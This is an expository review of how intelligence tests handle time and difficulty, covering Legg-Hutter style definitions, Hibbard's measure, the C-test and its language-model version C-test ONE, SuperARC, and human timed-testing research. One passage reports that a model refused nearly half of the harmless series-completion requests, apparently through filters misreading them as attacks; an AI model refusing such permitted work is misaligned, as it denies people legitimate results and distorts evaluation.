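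Unlike Legg and Hutter, they would limit the solver's own time. Without a limit, they argue, an exhaustive search might count as an intelligent method, and building an intelligent machine would look easier than it is. But choosing the limit is difficult when the solver might be a person or a program that acts in microseconds. A deadline for each action would have to suit both, and fixed intervals between actions would leave the fast solver waiting.

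The test gives the solver a slot of time in each environment and lets it act as often as it likes. It averages the rewards, because adding them up would favour a fast solver that is only slightly better than random. But a solver could then act randomly at high speed until its average happened to be positive, and stop. To prevent this, the test ignores a larger share of a solver's latest actions the longer it stays idle. If a solver makes 100 moves in the first half of a slot and then stops, only its first 50 moves count, which excludes the lucky run that led it to stop. As the idle time grows, its score for the environment goes to zero.

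The whole procedure, which they call an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment, is short:

1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a slot of one microsecond.
2. Choose a new environment at about the current complexity and let the solver act until the slot ends.
3. Multiply the complexity by 1 plus half the average reward. A reward of 1 raises it by half, and a reward of −1 halves it.
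4. Make the next slot one and a half times as long, and repeat from step 2.
5. When the test stops, report the average reward over all the environments used.

No environment comes up twice, so the solver can't benefit from memorising one. If the test runs out of unused environments at the current level, it raises the complexity anyway. The proportional adjustment in step 3 prevents a solver from cheating by doing slightly badly to get easy environments again. A large drop in complexity requires large negative rewards, which count in the final score.

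A random solver should average 0, however fast it is. A very fast and very intelligent program could score above 0 within microseconds. A person would have no time to act in the early slots and would score only once the slots were long enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say a longer test reduces the influence of speed.

That is true, but the influence falls very slowly. Suppose a person needs at least a second to make a move. The first 35 slots are all shorter than that, so the person cannot move in any of them. Together they last only about three seconds, yet each counts as much in the average as the long slots that follow. After nine and a half minutes, 48 slots have passed, and a person who got the maximum reward in each of the other 13 would average only about 0.27. A program that acts within a microsecond does not face this limit. The test would have to run for seven weeks before the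 person could average 0.5.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let a tester who knows something about the solver choose other starting values. Starting with a slot of one second would remove most of the zeros for people. But scores from tests with different starting values would not be directly comparable, which is the reason they give for not tailoring a test to the solver in advance. They also define a version that counts rounds instead of seconds, in which a slow solver loses no points but takes longer to test.

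The authors prove little about the score a solver ends up with. If a solver reached a complexity at which it earned nothing, the level would stop rising and the solver's average would approach zero as the test went on, however high that level was. They don't expect this to happen, because large environments contain many simple patterns that a solver can still exploit, but they leave open whether this holds for their complexity measure.

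### The first prototype

Insa Cabrera's master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), tried out a prototype of a universal intelligence test on people and on Q-learning, a standard learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation, and corrects the table after every move. It has no knowledge of the world and no language. The aim was to check whether the test would place such different solvers sensibly on the same scale.

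The environments were small networks of cells connected by passages. Two objects called Good and Evil moved in the same pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. The solver had to work out how they moved and stay close to Good. Twenty people and a Q-learning agent each did seven exercises, with three to nine cells. The prototype allowed a fixed number of moves in each exercise and did not adapt to the solver, so it left out the timing rules of the full test.

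People and Q-learning got similar scores, with no statistically significant difference. The exercises probably didn't call on the abilities in which people were better, since almost nobody would conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person in 2011. A table of expected rewards can work well in a network of nine cells, where few situations arise, and the people could make little use of what they knew about the world. Adding a clock would probably not have corrected the result, because Q-learning needs far less than a second for each move. Insa Cabrera later proposed a better adjustment of complexity, environments that call for social behaviour, and more reliable results.

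### Hibbard's measure

Hibbard, a computer scientist, also objected to the weight that Legg and Hutter give to simple environments. In an early proposal, he left out every environment below some level of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that it isn't clear how to choose the level, and that a test without simple environments can't measure weak solvers. Hibbard's 2011 paper *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* proposes a different measure, which ranks a solver by the hardest set of opponents it can defeat.

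The solver is a predictor, and its opponent is a program called an evader. In each turn the evader chooses a bit while the predictor tries to guess it, and both can see all the earlier turns. The predictor defeats the evader if, from some turn onwards, it always guesses right. An evader that alternates between 0 and 1 is easy to defeat, but one that calculates each bit from the whole history of the game may be much harder.

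Hibbard ranks evaders by how fast their running time grows with the number of turns. The scale comes from a list of functions *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and so on, which contains all the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, and they include *n*², 2ⁿ and much faster-growing functions. Level *m* of the scale is

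$$f_m(k) = \max_{i \le m,\; j \le k} g_i(j)$$

which is the largest value that any of the first *m* functions has reached by turn *k*. A predictor's intelligence is the highest *m* for which it defeats every evader whose running time eventually stays below $f_m$.

For each level, an exhaustive search through programs is good enough, as it was for sequences with a fixed time limit per bit. The predictor copies one evader program until that program guesses wrong or exceeds the time limit, then moves on to the next, and eventually reaches the one its opponent is running. (To allow for evaders that are slow only at the start, it also has to try each program with larger and larger time allowances.)

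No predictor defeats every evader, because an evader can contain a copy of the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts, as in Legg's proof about predictors. Here the argument bounds the predictor's running time instead of its length, since the evader takes only slightly longer to run than the predictor it copies. A predictor that defeats all evaders that run in up to *n*³ steps must therefore sometimes need about *n*³ steps.

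The predictor has no deadline and can reach the higher levels only by being slow, which is odd for a measure of intelligence that counts time. A quick predictor can't score high however well designed it is, while the exhaustive method above can reach any level given a large enough time limit. The measure shows how much computation a predictor can anticipate, but it doesn't reward efficiency.

Growth rates also don't reflect performance in the early turns. An evader that takes *n*² steps on turn *n* has a faster-growing running time than one that takes a million times *n*, although it is quicker until turn one million. The exhaustive predictor may make an enormous number of wrong guesses before it finds the right program, and none of them affects its score. Hibbard's paper gives a second version of the measure, for machines with finite memory, that does include the number of time steps a solver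 needs to pass the test.

The level numbers mean very little. They change if the functions are put in a different order, and no number is high enough for a predictor whose time limit outgrows every function on the list, because it defeats all the evaders the scale covers. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), by the logician Samuel Alexander and Hibbard, separates the original proposal into two ideas. One is to measure a predictor by the growth rates of the running times it can defeat. The other is to measure growth with a list of functions, which is just one somewhat arbitrary way to do it.

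One of their alternatives uses big-O notation, which groups running times that differ by at most a constant factor, so 5*n*² and 100*n*² are in the same class. A predictor's result is then a class of growth rates instead of a number, and two predictors may not be comparable, because one function can be larger than another on even turns and smaller on odd ones.

Other alternatives use hierarchies of functions that logicians number with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers to ω, ω + 1 and beyond. The scores depend heavily on the choice of hierarchy. In the usual fast-growing hierarchy, level 1 is 2*n*, level 2 is *n* × 2ⁿ, and level 3 grows faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. A predictor that handles evaders with running times up to *n*² gets the same score as one that handles *n*¹⁰⁰, if both fail at level 2. In the slow-growing hierarchy, ω corresponds to *n*, ω² to *n*²,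 and ω to the power ω to *n*ⁿ, so the two predictors get different scores. These scales depend less on an arbitrary list, but they don't add a deadline for the predictor either.

### Whose running time counts

| Measure | Solver's running time | Running time on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Counts, through the number of problems finished by time *T* | The generator and checker must run in polynomial time |
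| Universal intelligence | Does not count | Does not count, unless *Kt* replaces *K* |
| AIXItl | Each candidate program gets *t* steps per round, but AIXItl itself takes about 2ˡ × *t* | Does not count |
| Anytime test | Counts in seconds, through the length of each slot | Counts towards the environment's complexity |
| Hibbard's measure | Does not count | The growth of the evader's running time sets the level |

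If two solvers give the same answers but one takes twice as long, only Smith's score and the timed version of the anytime test can distinguish them.

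## Tests whose difficulty is calculated in bits

The formal definitions leave a tester to find suitable problems and work out how complex each one is. In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado did both for letter-series completion, a kind of problem already used in IQ tests, and called the result the C-test, with C for comprehension. Its difficulty scale is based on *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a tester can rank the items before anyone has tried them.

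IQ tests instead judge an item's difficulty by how many people get it wrong. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) argues that this can't work for machines, because anyone could write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones.

### The original C-test

Each series comes from a program for a computer with only a few kinds of instruction. To grade a series, the tester tries programs in order of length, starting with the shortest, until one prints it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the difficulty, *k*, as basically the number of instructions in that program, although the full measure also counts running time.

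A series with a difficulty of 9 begins a, d, g, j and continues with m, because it moves three letters at a time. A series with a difficulty of 12 begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between two series, where one goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other goes forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. The test used difficulties from 7 to 14. Its designers found series below 7 trivial and series above 14 really challenging.

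The tester must also ensure that each series has only one reasonable continuation, unlike Smith's 1, 3, 7, 13, which has at least four. The C-test therefore requires every item to be *unquestionable*, meaning that no program of about the same length as the shortest one prints the visible letters and then continues differently. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because two programs of about equal length continue it differently. One writes the *n*th letter *n* times, so the next letter is c. The other writes a once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d.

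Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave the C-test to people who also took IQ tests, and the two sets of scores correlated strongly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that the experiment was amateur and that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. The correlation is evidence that the C-test measures something IQ tests also measure, but it doesn't validate the difficulty scale, which requires checking whether solvers fail more often as the calculated difficulty rises. A 2026 version of the test checks this for AI models.

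Legg and Hutter criticise the C-test for being static, since a series of letters doesn't react to anything the solver does. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) discusses a problem that arises when the scale is extended to games and mazes. In the C-test, the program that prints a series is also the solution, so one number measures the complexity of both. A maze with a thousand irregular rooms takes a long program to describe, but a solver may escape by always following the left-hand wall. Hernández-Orallo concludes that difficulty depends on the complexity of the solution, and that the complexity of the environment is roughly an upper bound. The anytime test, which grades environments by their own complexity, can therefore rate an easy environment as hard.

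### A student's program that passed IQ tests

In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have computers take real IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that a program from a student project had already done so. Sanghi and Dowe had described the program in 2003. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, and it scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests.

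The program handled only two kinds of question, finding a missing letter or number in a series and finding a prefix or suffix that completes several words. For every other kind, such as picking the odd one out, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the average score for random guessing. For series, it checked a list of common patterns, including constant differences, constant ratios, squares, cubes and Fibonacci numbers. One example is 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, in which each number from the third onward is the sum of the previous two plus 2. Many people would find this hard, but a program that already contains the formula "sum of the previous two plus a constant" only has to work out the constant.

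The same program scored slightly better than people on the C-test and solved some items with a high *k*. *k* can still be correct for these items, because it measures the difficulty for a solver that starts with nothing but a programming language. The student had built the likely patterns into the program, which left very little to search for. Even an endless supply of items is therefore not enough if they all belong to a few families, because a programmer can list the families.

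Other narrow programs have done well on similar questions. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a system that searches for patterns using a simple model of human thought and limited computing resources. It solved 28 of the 38 number series in the IST, an IQ test, scoring above the human average. The general mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica solved 9 each, and WolframAlpha solved 12.

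Test makers could keep choosing questions that people pass and current programs fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test distinguishes people from current programs, but its makers have to replace it whenever programs improve.

### A language model as the reference machine

For the simple computer in the original C-test, the names of the months are just a long string of letters, so a series about months needs a long program. In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a new version, C-test ONE, that uses a language model in place of the simple computer. This reference machine already contains a lot of general knowledge, and a program for it can be a short hint in English, such as "Month names reversed". The difficulty of continuing a series is

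$$Kt(s \mid t) = \min_p \{c(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau(p \mid t)\}$$

where *t* is the visible part of the series, *s* is the part to come, and *p* is a hint that makes the reference machine continue correctly.

The hint's length in bits, *c*, is calculated from the probabilities that the reference machine assigns to the hint's tokens, given the visible terms. A token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10. The running time, τ, is the number of tokens the machine generates while following the hint, including its reasoning. If the machine can continue the series without a hint, *c* is zero and the difficulty depends only on τ.

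C-test ONE produces its items in four steps:

1. The language model Gemini 3.6 Flash receives a theme, such as the point values of snooker balls, and writes a rule and the series that follows from it.
2. The same model runs the rule several times without seeing the earlier result. The item survives only if the results agree.
3. The model writes other wordings of the rule, as well as rival rules that fit the visible terms but then continue differently. The item is unquestionable once it shows enough terms that every rival costs clearly more than the cheapest wording of the true rule. The required margin is the cost of adding an exception, such as "except for term 6", because otherwise the true rule with an exception would always count as a rival.
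4. The reference machine reads the visible terms together with various hints and tries to write up to 20 more terms. If any hint works, the item counts as *certified*, and the formula gives its difficulty.

The main reference machine is Qwen3-14B, an open model much weaker than most of the models that took the test. It can certify items that stronger models fail because following a rule is easier than discovering it. Similarly, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product without having to factor it. Of 151 items, 107 had rules that gave consistent results, 71 of those were unquestionable, and Qwen3-14B certified 51.

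### Months spelled backwards

One of the easier items begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is the first three letters of a month's name spelled backwards, followed by the term's position in the series. The months run in order and repeat, so January returns after December as yra13. The next terms are enu6, ylu7, tsu8, reb9 and reb10.

The shortest wording of the whole rule is 128.3 bits long. The margin for exceptions is 20.6 bits, so any alternative rule of 148.9 bits or less would make the item questionable. Five terms are enough, because the shortest alternative is 159.5 bits long. It states the five visible terms and then repeats a constant, and strings like "hcr3" take many bits to state because they are very improbable in ordinary text.

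Without a hint, Qwen3-14B treated the letters as numbers, looked for differences between them and failed. With the hint "nth month" (38.4 bits), it worked out that the letters came from the ends of the month names but got only four of the 20 terms right. Given the hint "month names reversed" (39.5 bits), it wrote all 20 terms correctly in 1,792 tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 1,792 is 10.8, and adding this to the hint's 39.5 bits gives the item a difficulty of 50.3 bits.

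This figure is probably slightly too high. The hint "Months reversed" would have taken only 38.0 bits, but the procedure tries a limited number of hints and did not try that one. The calculated difficulty is always an upper bound, since someone could still find a hint that works and takes fewer bits.

Twelve models tried the item three times each, and 21 of the 36 attempts were right. The six strongest models succeeded every time. The most common wrong answer repeated the visible letters with new numbers (yra6, yra7, hcr8, lir9, yam10).

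### How the twelve models scored

Ten of the twelve models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other two were small open models. They had to give the next five terms of each series, and an attempt counted as correct only if all five were right. The success rate fell steadily as the calculated difficulty rose.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success rate, all twelve models | Success rate, six strongest models |
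|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between difficulty and success is −0.79, where −1 would mean that the models did worse on every harder item. With so few items, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.87 to −0.67. This is good evidence that the scale orders the items sensibly, but simpler measures do almost as well. For example, the number of characters in the original rule has a correlation of −0.68 with success, though only among items that have already passed all the checks.

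A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50 percent success. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, has an ability of about 160 bits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 has an ability of about 87 bits. For the ten models that are also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability has a rank correlation of +0.76 with the index, which combines results from many other AI tests.

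Hernández-Orallo also wanted items that current models can't solve, so that the test would remain useful as they improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's supra-intelligence window, as Hernández-Orallo calls it, runs from 190 bits, where the model's fitted success rate falls below one third, to 380 bits, the difficulty of the hardest certified item. The window contains only ten items, with none between 303 and 380 bits, so removing the hardest item would narrow it from 190 bits to 113. GPT-5.6 Sol still got 27 percent of its attempts on these ten items right and solved two of them on most attempts. On seven of the ten, none of the six strongest models succeeded on most attempts.

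One of the unsolved items, at 303 bits, lists snooker balls with numbers: red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71 and so on. For the fourth ball, the rule multiplies its position by its points value (4 × 4 = 16), squares the result (256), adds up the digits (13), adds the position again (17) and reverses the digits (71). It then halves the result if it is even. After seeing 60 terms, nearly every model continued the colours correctly, but no attempt got all five numbers right.

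The checks missed a few faulty items. One uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers but shows only terms below 10, so a solver has no reason to drop the other digits from later terms. The item should have been rejected because the plain Fibonacci sequence is a simpler rule that fits the same terms, but the composing model never generated that rule as an alternative. Without the three items of this kind, the correlation rises to −0.84.

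Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly half of the requests, perhaps because safety filters misclassified the strange-looking series as attacks. The test passed the refused requests to another model, which seems to have supplied about two fifths of the answers credited to Fable, so Fable's score may not reflect its ability alone.

### What a bit is worth

Each extra bit of *Kt* doubles the length of a universal search. Hernández-Orallo describes the new scale the same way, with each added bit representing twice as much computation. On that reading, solving the 50.3-bit months item by trying hints in order of probability would take about 1.4 quadrillion tokens. The strongest models solved it every time with at most 16,000 tokens, enough for only about 14 bits of such a search.

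Better knowledge explains part of the difference. Models can also discover the parts of a rule separately. If a rule has two parts of 20 bits each, a solver that must guess both at once may need 2⁴⁰ tries, or about a trillion. If it can confirm the first part before looking for the second, it needs at most 2²¹, or about two million. In the months item, a solver can recognise the months first and then work out the spelling. The calculated difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much work an examinee does.

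An item's difficulty in bits also depends on the reference machine. The months item has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, 114 with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 128 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, because the last two needed the whole rule instead of a short hint. The twelve examinees rank in nearly the same order with all three machines, and the ability scores from one machine are roughly proportional to those from another. Hernández-Orallo takes this as tentative support for a ratio scale, like two temperature scales that share absolute zero but have different units.

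That is a reasonable defence of the ranking and of statements such as "twice as able". But it makes bits hard to convert into computation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are about 15 bits apart on the scale set by Qwen3-14B and about 27 on the scale set by Qwen3-8B. If each bit doubled the search, the same gap would be a factor of about 33,000 on the first scale and more than a hundred million on the second.

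### Running a pattern and finding it

The running time in *Kt* is the time it takes to produce a series once the rule is known, and it contributes to the item's difficulty. The time a solver takes to find the rule doesn't count. In the series 2, 3, 7, 43, each number is one more than the product of all the earlier ones. Many people could spot this in a minute, but the numbers roughly double in length each time, so the thirtieth would take a very long time to write out. By contrast, a person could work out each term of the snooker series in under a minute but might never find the rule.

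The running time of the pattern hardly affects the scores in C-test ONE. If we leave it out and grade the items by the size of the hint alone, the correlation with success changes only from −0.79 to −0.78. The time term is small because it is a logarithm. It ranges from about 8 bits to less than 14, while the total difficulty ranges from 8 to 380. One of the slowest certified rules took 10,464 tokens to run, which added 13.4 bits to that item's total of 200.7. Hernández-Orallo keeps the term for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more for long tasks in which AI agents act on their surroundings.

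The examinees had a time budget, measured in tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol and three of the Claude models could write up to 16,000 tokens per reply, the other six commercial models up to 8,000, and the two small models up to 2,048. Hernández-Orallo set the budgets roughly in proportion to each model's power and needs. A reply that reached the limit without an answer counted as a failure.

Eight of the twelve models never ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference to them. GPT-5 nano ran out on 73 of its 213 replies to the unquestionable items, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 50. Sonnet ran out on about a quarter of its replies whether the budget was 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Hernández-Orallo concludes that larger budgets would not have noticeably changed any model's results, but never gave GPT-5 nano more than 8,000 tokens.

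The ability score is therefore close to a measure of intelligence under the timed definition, but solvers had different limits, and a 50 percent success rate is a weak standard of reliability. If we require a 90 percent success rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve gives it a score of about 63 bits instead of 160.

C-test items come with a difficulty scale and a way to check answers, but neither determines the time limit. The tester has to choose it separately, and a score means little without it. Hernández-Orallo accepts this for reasoning models, writing that "an examinee is a pair model and budget". To compare the models themselves, a tester would have to give them all the same budget, and preferably repeat the test with several budgets.

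### SuperARC

*SuperARC*, another recent test, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, is also based on algorithmic information theory but is designed to exclude general knowledge. It mainly uses sequences of digits. The researchers estimate the complexity of a short sequence by running a very large number of small programs and counting how many print it. The more programs print the sequence, the simpler they consider it. For longer sequences, they combine the estimates for shorter blocks.

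In one task, AI models that specialise in predicting time series had to supply the last digit of a binary sequence. On sequences with a recursive pattern, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70 percent of the time. Two others, TimeGPT-1 and Chronos, barely reached 50 percent, the rate expected from coin tosses. All the models did poorly on random sequences, as expected. With larger digits, predictions became less accurate as complexity increased.

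General language models had to write a formula or a program that reproduces a given sequence. As the sequences became more complex, the answers became longer and less compressible, and the models often just printed the digits. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also report that newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones. They conclude that language models can progress further only if combined with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs.

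That conclusion is too strong for these results. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also use the same method to estimate complexity and as their gold standard for prediction, which gives the method an advantage on sequences it has classified as simple.

Hernández-Orallo, who designed a rival test, makes three criticisms of SuperARC. It uses a fixed collection of mostly binary sequences. It does not require each sequence to have only one reasonable continuation, so a model can lose marks for an answer that is just as reasonable as the official one. And it treats shared culture as contamination, which leaves the models with little to use except the digits. He is therefore not surprised that they mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence".

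Most binary strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so printing the string can be the right answer. A model that prints a string has failed only if a shorter rule generates it.

The *SuperARC* paper appeared before this criticism but takes a position on the first point. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that their framework doesn't depend on any particular set of problems, and that a tester can keep increasing the complexity to counter memorisation. That is a fair answer for the framework, though a tester would have to generate fresh sequences each time to benefit. This answer doesn't address unquestionability. There is also a case for excluding culture, because C-test ONE draws mostly on English and Western material, as Hernández-Orallo acknowledges, and this would put a solver from elsewhere at a disadvantage.

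SuperARC also differs from the definition in how it treats time. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't expect people to do well on its prediction tasks, but argue that people could solve them in principle. They therefore count the tasks as part of general intelligence, which they describe as the full range of human capabilities "without time constraints". With unlimited time, a person with pencil and paper could run all the small programs, and so could any universal machine. Their gold standard works in much the same way, except that computers have already done the exhaustive search.

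## What timed tests show about speed and ability in people

Anyone who gives a person a C-test has to choose a time limit, and psychologists have faced the same choice with IQ tests for about a century. They gave the earliest intelligence tests to one person at a time and put little emphasis on speed. Speed became more important in the 1910s, when the US Army started testing recruits in groups. According to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, the reason was arguably efficiency more than any theory of intelligence.

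### Level, range and speed

In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926), Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues separated three quantities that most tests of the time mixed together. *Level* is the difficulty of the hardest tasks a person can do, *range* is how many tasks of the same difficulty they can do, and *speed* is how long each task takes them. A task is difficult for a group if few members can do it even when they have so much time that adding more wouldn't help any others succeed. A task therefore doesn't count as difficult just because it is long.

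They represented a person's intellect as a chart with 20 rows, one for each level of difficulty, and 16 squares in each row, one for each task. A shaded square marks a task the person can't do, and every other square contains the time the person needs. Under the timed definition, a person's intelligence is the number of the highest row in which nearly every square contains a time below the limit.

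Thorndike and colleagues considered level by far the most important of the three, because nothing else can replace it. If the best available person does ten tasks a minute and we need twenty, we can add five ordinary people who do two a minute each. But if nobody can do tasks of a certain difficulty, hiring more people doesn't help. This argument is about what is useful to society, and it assumes that the work divides into separate tasks, which isn't true of a chess game, where five slow players can't replace one fast one.

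*Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* credits Thorndike with the view that if two people can answer the same questions, the quicker one is more intelligent. Thorndike's own book mentions this principle but warns that people would not accept it as an axiom. In its theorem about speed, the book replaces "better" with "quicker" to avoid assuming that speed can make up for a lower level.

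### Thurstone's surface

In *Ability, motivation, and speed*, Thurstone (1937) described how a person's probability of success on one kind of task depends on both difficulty and time. The probability falls as tasks get harder and rises as the time increases. Thurstone defined the person's ability as the difficulty at which the probability of success is one half "in infinite time". Motivation makes a person work faster, but on this definition it doesn't change their ability.

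Thurstone drew the surface without giving a formula for it. A model that Wang and Hanson published in 2005 has a suitable shape. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, reviews it along with several others. In simplified form, the probability of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \rho/t - b)}}$$

where θ is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *t* is the time spent on it and ρ is the person's slowness. The table shows the surface for an invented person with an ability of 6 and a slowness of 4, with time in minutes.

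| Difficulty | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | Unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 6 | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

A score at a fixed time describes one slice of this surface, here one column. If the score is the difficulty at which the person solves half the tasks, this person scores 2 with one minute per task, 4 with two minutes, 5 with four minutes and 6 with unlimited time. In general, the score is θ − ρ/*t*. Requiring nine successes out of ten would lower every score by about 2.2 points.

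The rows correspond to the other version of the definition, which fixes the problem and measures the time. The person needs two minutes for an even chance of solving a problem of difficulty 4, and four minutes for one of difficulty 5. From difficulty 6 upwards, no amount of time gives an even chance.

A test with one time limit can't separate ability from slowness. Someone with an ability of 5 and a slowness of 2 would also score 4 with two minutes per task, despite having a lower ability in Thurstone's sense. A second test with a different limit would distinguish the two people.

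In some models, ability in Thurstone's sense isn't finite. Van der Linden describes one by Edward Roskam, in which a person's effective ability on a task is mental speed multiplied by time, so enough time can make up for any amount of difficulty. People seem to reach a limit, although the model describes blind search well. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (Kyllonen and Zu, 2016) describes an experiment in which David Lohman set different deadlines for mental rotation problems, which require people to imagine turning a figure around. Accuracy rose with the time allowed and then levelled off, at a lower point for people of low ability, particularly on the more complex problems.

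### Speed tests and power tests

In 1950, the psychologist Harold Gulliksen distinguished two ideal kinds of test. A pure speed test has an unlimited number of items, so easy that everyone gets them right, so people differ only in how many they finish. A pure power test has items of varying difficulty and no time limit. Van der Linden argues that no real test is purely one or the other. People make mistakes even on easy items, and it seems odd to treat two people as equal on a power test if they get the same number right but one takes far less time.

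Test makers use rougher standards in practice. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, treated a major test as unspeeded if everyone finished at least three quarters of the questions and at least 80 percent of people reached the last one.

Even without a time limit, people stop working on a problem when they have had enough. W. D. Furneaux and Hans Eysenck, psychologists in London, therefore divided problem solving into speed, persistence and error. Persistence is how long someone continues before giving up, and error is the tendency to accept a wrong answer as right. On this view, someone who gives up on every hard problem after two minutes is in effect working under a two-minute limit per problem, even if the instructions allow more time. White (1973) developed a mathematical model of these differences in *Individual Differences in Speed, Accuracy and Persistence*.

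### The same test with and without a clock

Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze tested how much a time limit changes what a reasoning test measures. Kyllonen and Zu report that the pair gave people verbal, numerical and figural problems, with either a tight limit or two and a half times as long. The tight limit lowered scores by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, or roughly 22 to 30 points on an IQ scale. But the two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, or 0.93 after correcting for measurement error, so people who did well in one condition mostly did well in the other.

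Wilhelm and Schulze also measured how fast people could do simple mental tasks. With the same correction, this speed correlated 0.65 with the tightly timed scores and 0.45 with the others. Speed therefore mattered more under the tight limit, but it was still related to reasoning when people had much more time.

Ivailo Partchev and colleagues came closer to measuring Thurstone's slices directly. They used a verbal analogies test that allowed three minutes per item, much more than most people needed. Afterwards, they rescored the answers under a series of stricter limits, counting an answer as correct only if the person had given it before the cut-off. Scores under strict cut-offs mostly reflected how fast people worked, while scores under generous ones mostly reflected how many items people could solve. The two were almost uncorrelated in this test, so the limit largely determined which one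 the score measured.

The people in that study didn't know about the later cut-offs, so they had no reason to hurry. Knowing about a time limit also changes how people work. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, randomly assigned 295 students to solve 18 of Raven's matrices with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Each matrix is a pattern with a missing piece, which the student chooses from eight options.

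Students with a 20-minute limit scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than students without a limit, even though they took only ten minutes on average and almost all the untimed students also finished within 20 minutes. Students with a 10-minute limit scored 0.59 standard deviations below the untimed group. Running out of time explains little of this gap, because 84 of the 99 students with the 10-minute limit attempted every item.

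Students with a time limit were faster from the first item, and less accurate than untimed students who had spent the same time on an item. Gonthier suggests that some of them guessed more. So a person can score lower under a time limit than they would have by the same point without knowing about the limit. A tester who wants to know what people can do in 20 minutes could reduce this effect by telling them that nearly everyone finishes comfortably, as Gonthier recommends.

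Extra time in examinations has had much smaller effects. Brent Bridgeman and colleagues gave some people 35 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and gave others 23 questions in the same 30 minutes. The second group had about 50% more time per question but did no better, or only very slightly better. An experiment with the GRE, a test for graduate school, had similar results.

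The studies set out to check whether the normal time was sufficient, and Kyllonen and Zu explain that it probably was. Our invented person shows the same diminishing return. Increasing the time from one minute to a minute and a half raises the score by 1.3 points, but increasing it from four minutes to six raises it by only 0.3. However, the studies compared averages, and a small average gain could hide a large gain for a few people who work slowly.

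### Faster on easy problems, slower on hard ones

Much of the research on mental speed uses tasks so simple that almost everyone could do them correctly with enough time, such as pressing the button under whichever lamp lights up. In 2008, Sheppard and Vernon reviewed 172 studies of this kind with 53,542 participants. People with higher intelligence scores tended to react faster, and the average correlation between score and reaction time was about −0.24. Reaction time therefore accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in scores, although *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) describes the relationship as strong.

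Part of the relationship between speed and intelligence scores could arise because many intelligence tests are timed. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* reports a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and scores on a timed reasoning test. When the researchers statistically separated the effect of the time limit, the correlation was still −0.32, so the time limit explains some of the relationship but not most of it.

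The link between speed and reasoning may depend more on a person's unusually slow responses than on their typical reaction time. Florian Schmiedek and colleagues gave 135 people eight simple choice tasks, such as deciding whether a number was odd or even, and separated each person's typical reaction time from the long tail of slow responses. The size of the tail had a correlation of −0.72 with reasoning, which was stronger than the correlation for typical reaction time. This fits the idea that people who reason well have fewer lapses of attention, rather than faster brains overall.

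On harder problems, the relationship can reverse. Schirner and colleagues analysed 1,176 people's results on an untimed test of 24 pattern problems, similar to Raven's matrices. People with higher intelligence scores did better on separate tests of processing speed, but took longer to reach correct answers on the pattern problems. The correlation between general intelligence and the median time for a correct answer was 0.50.

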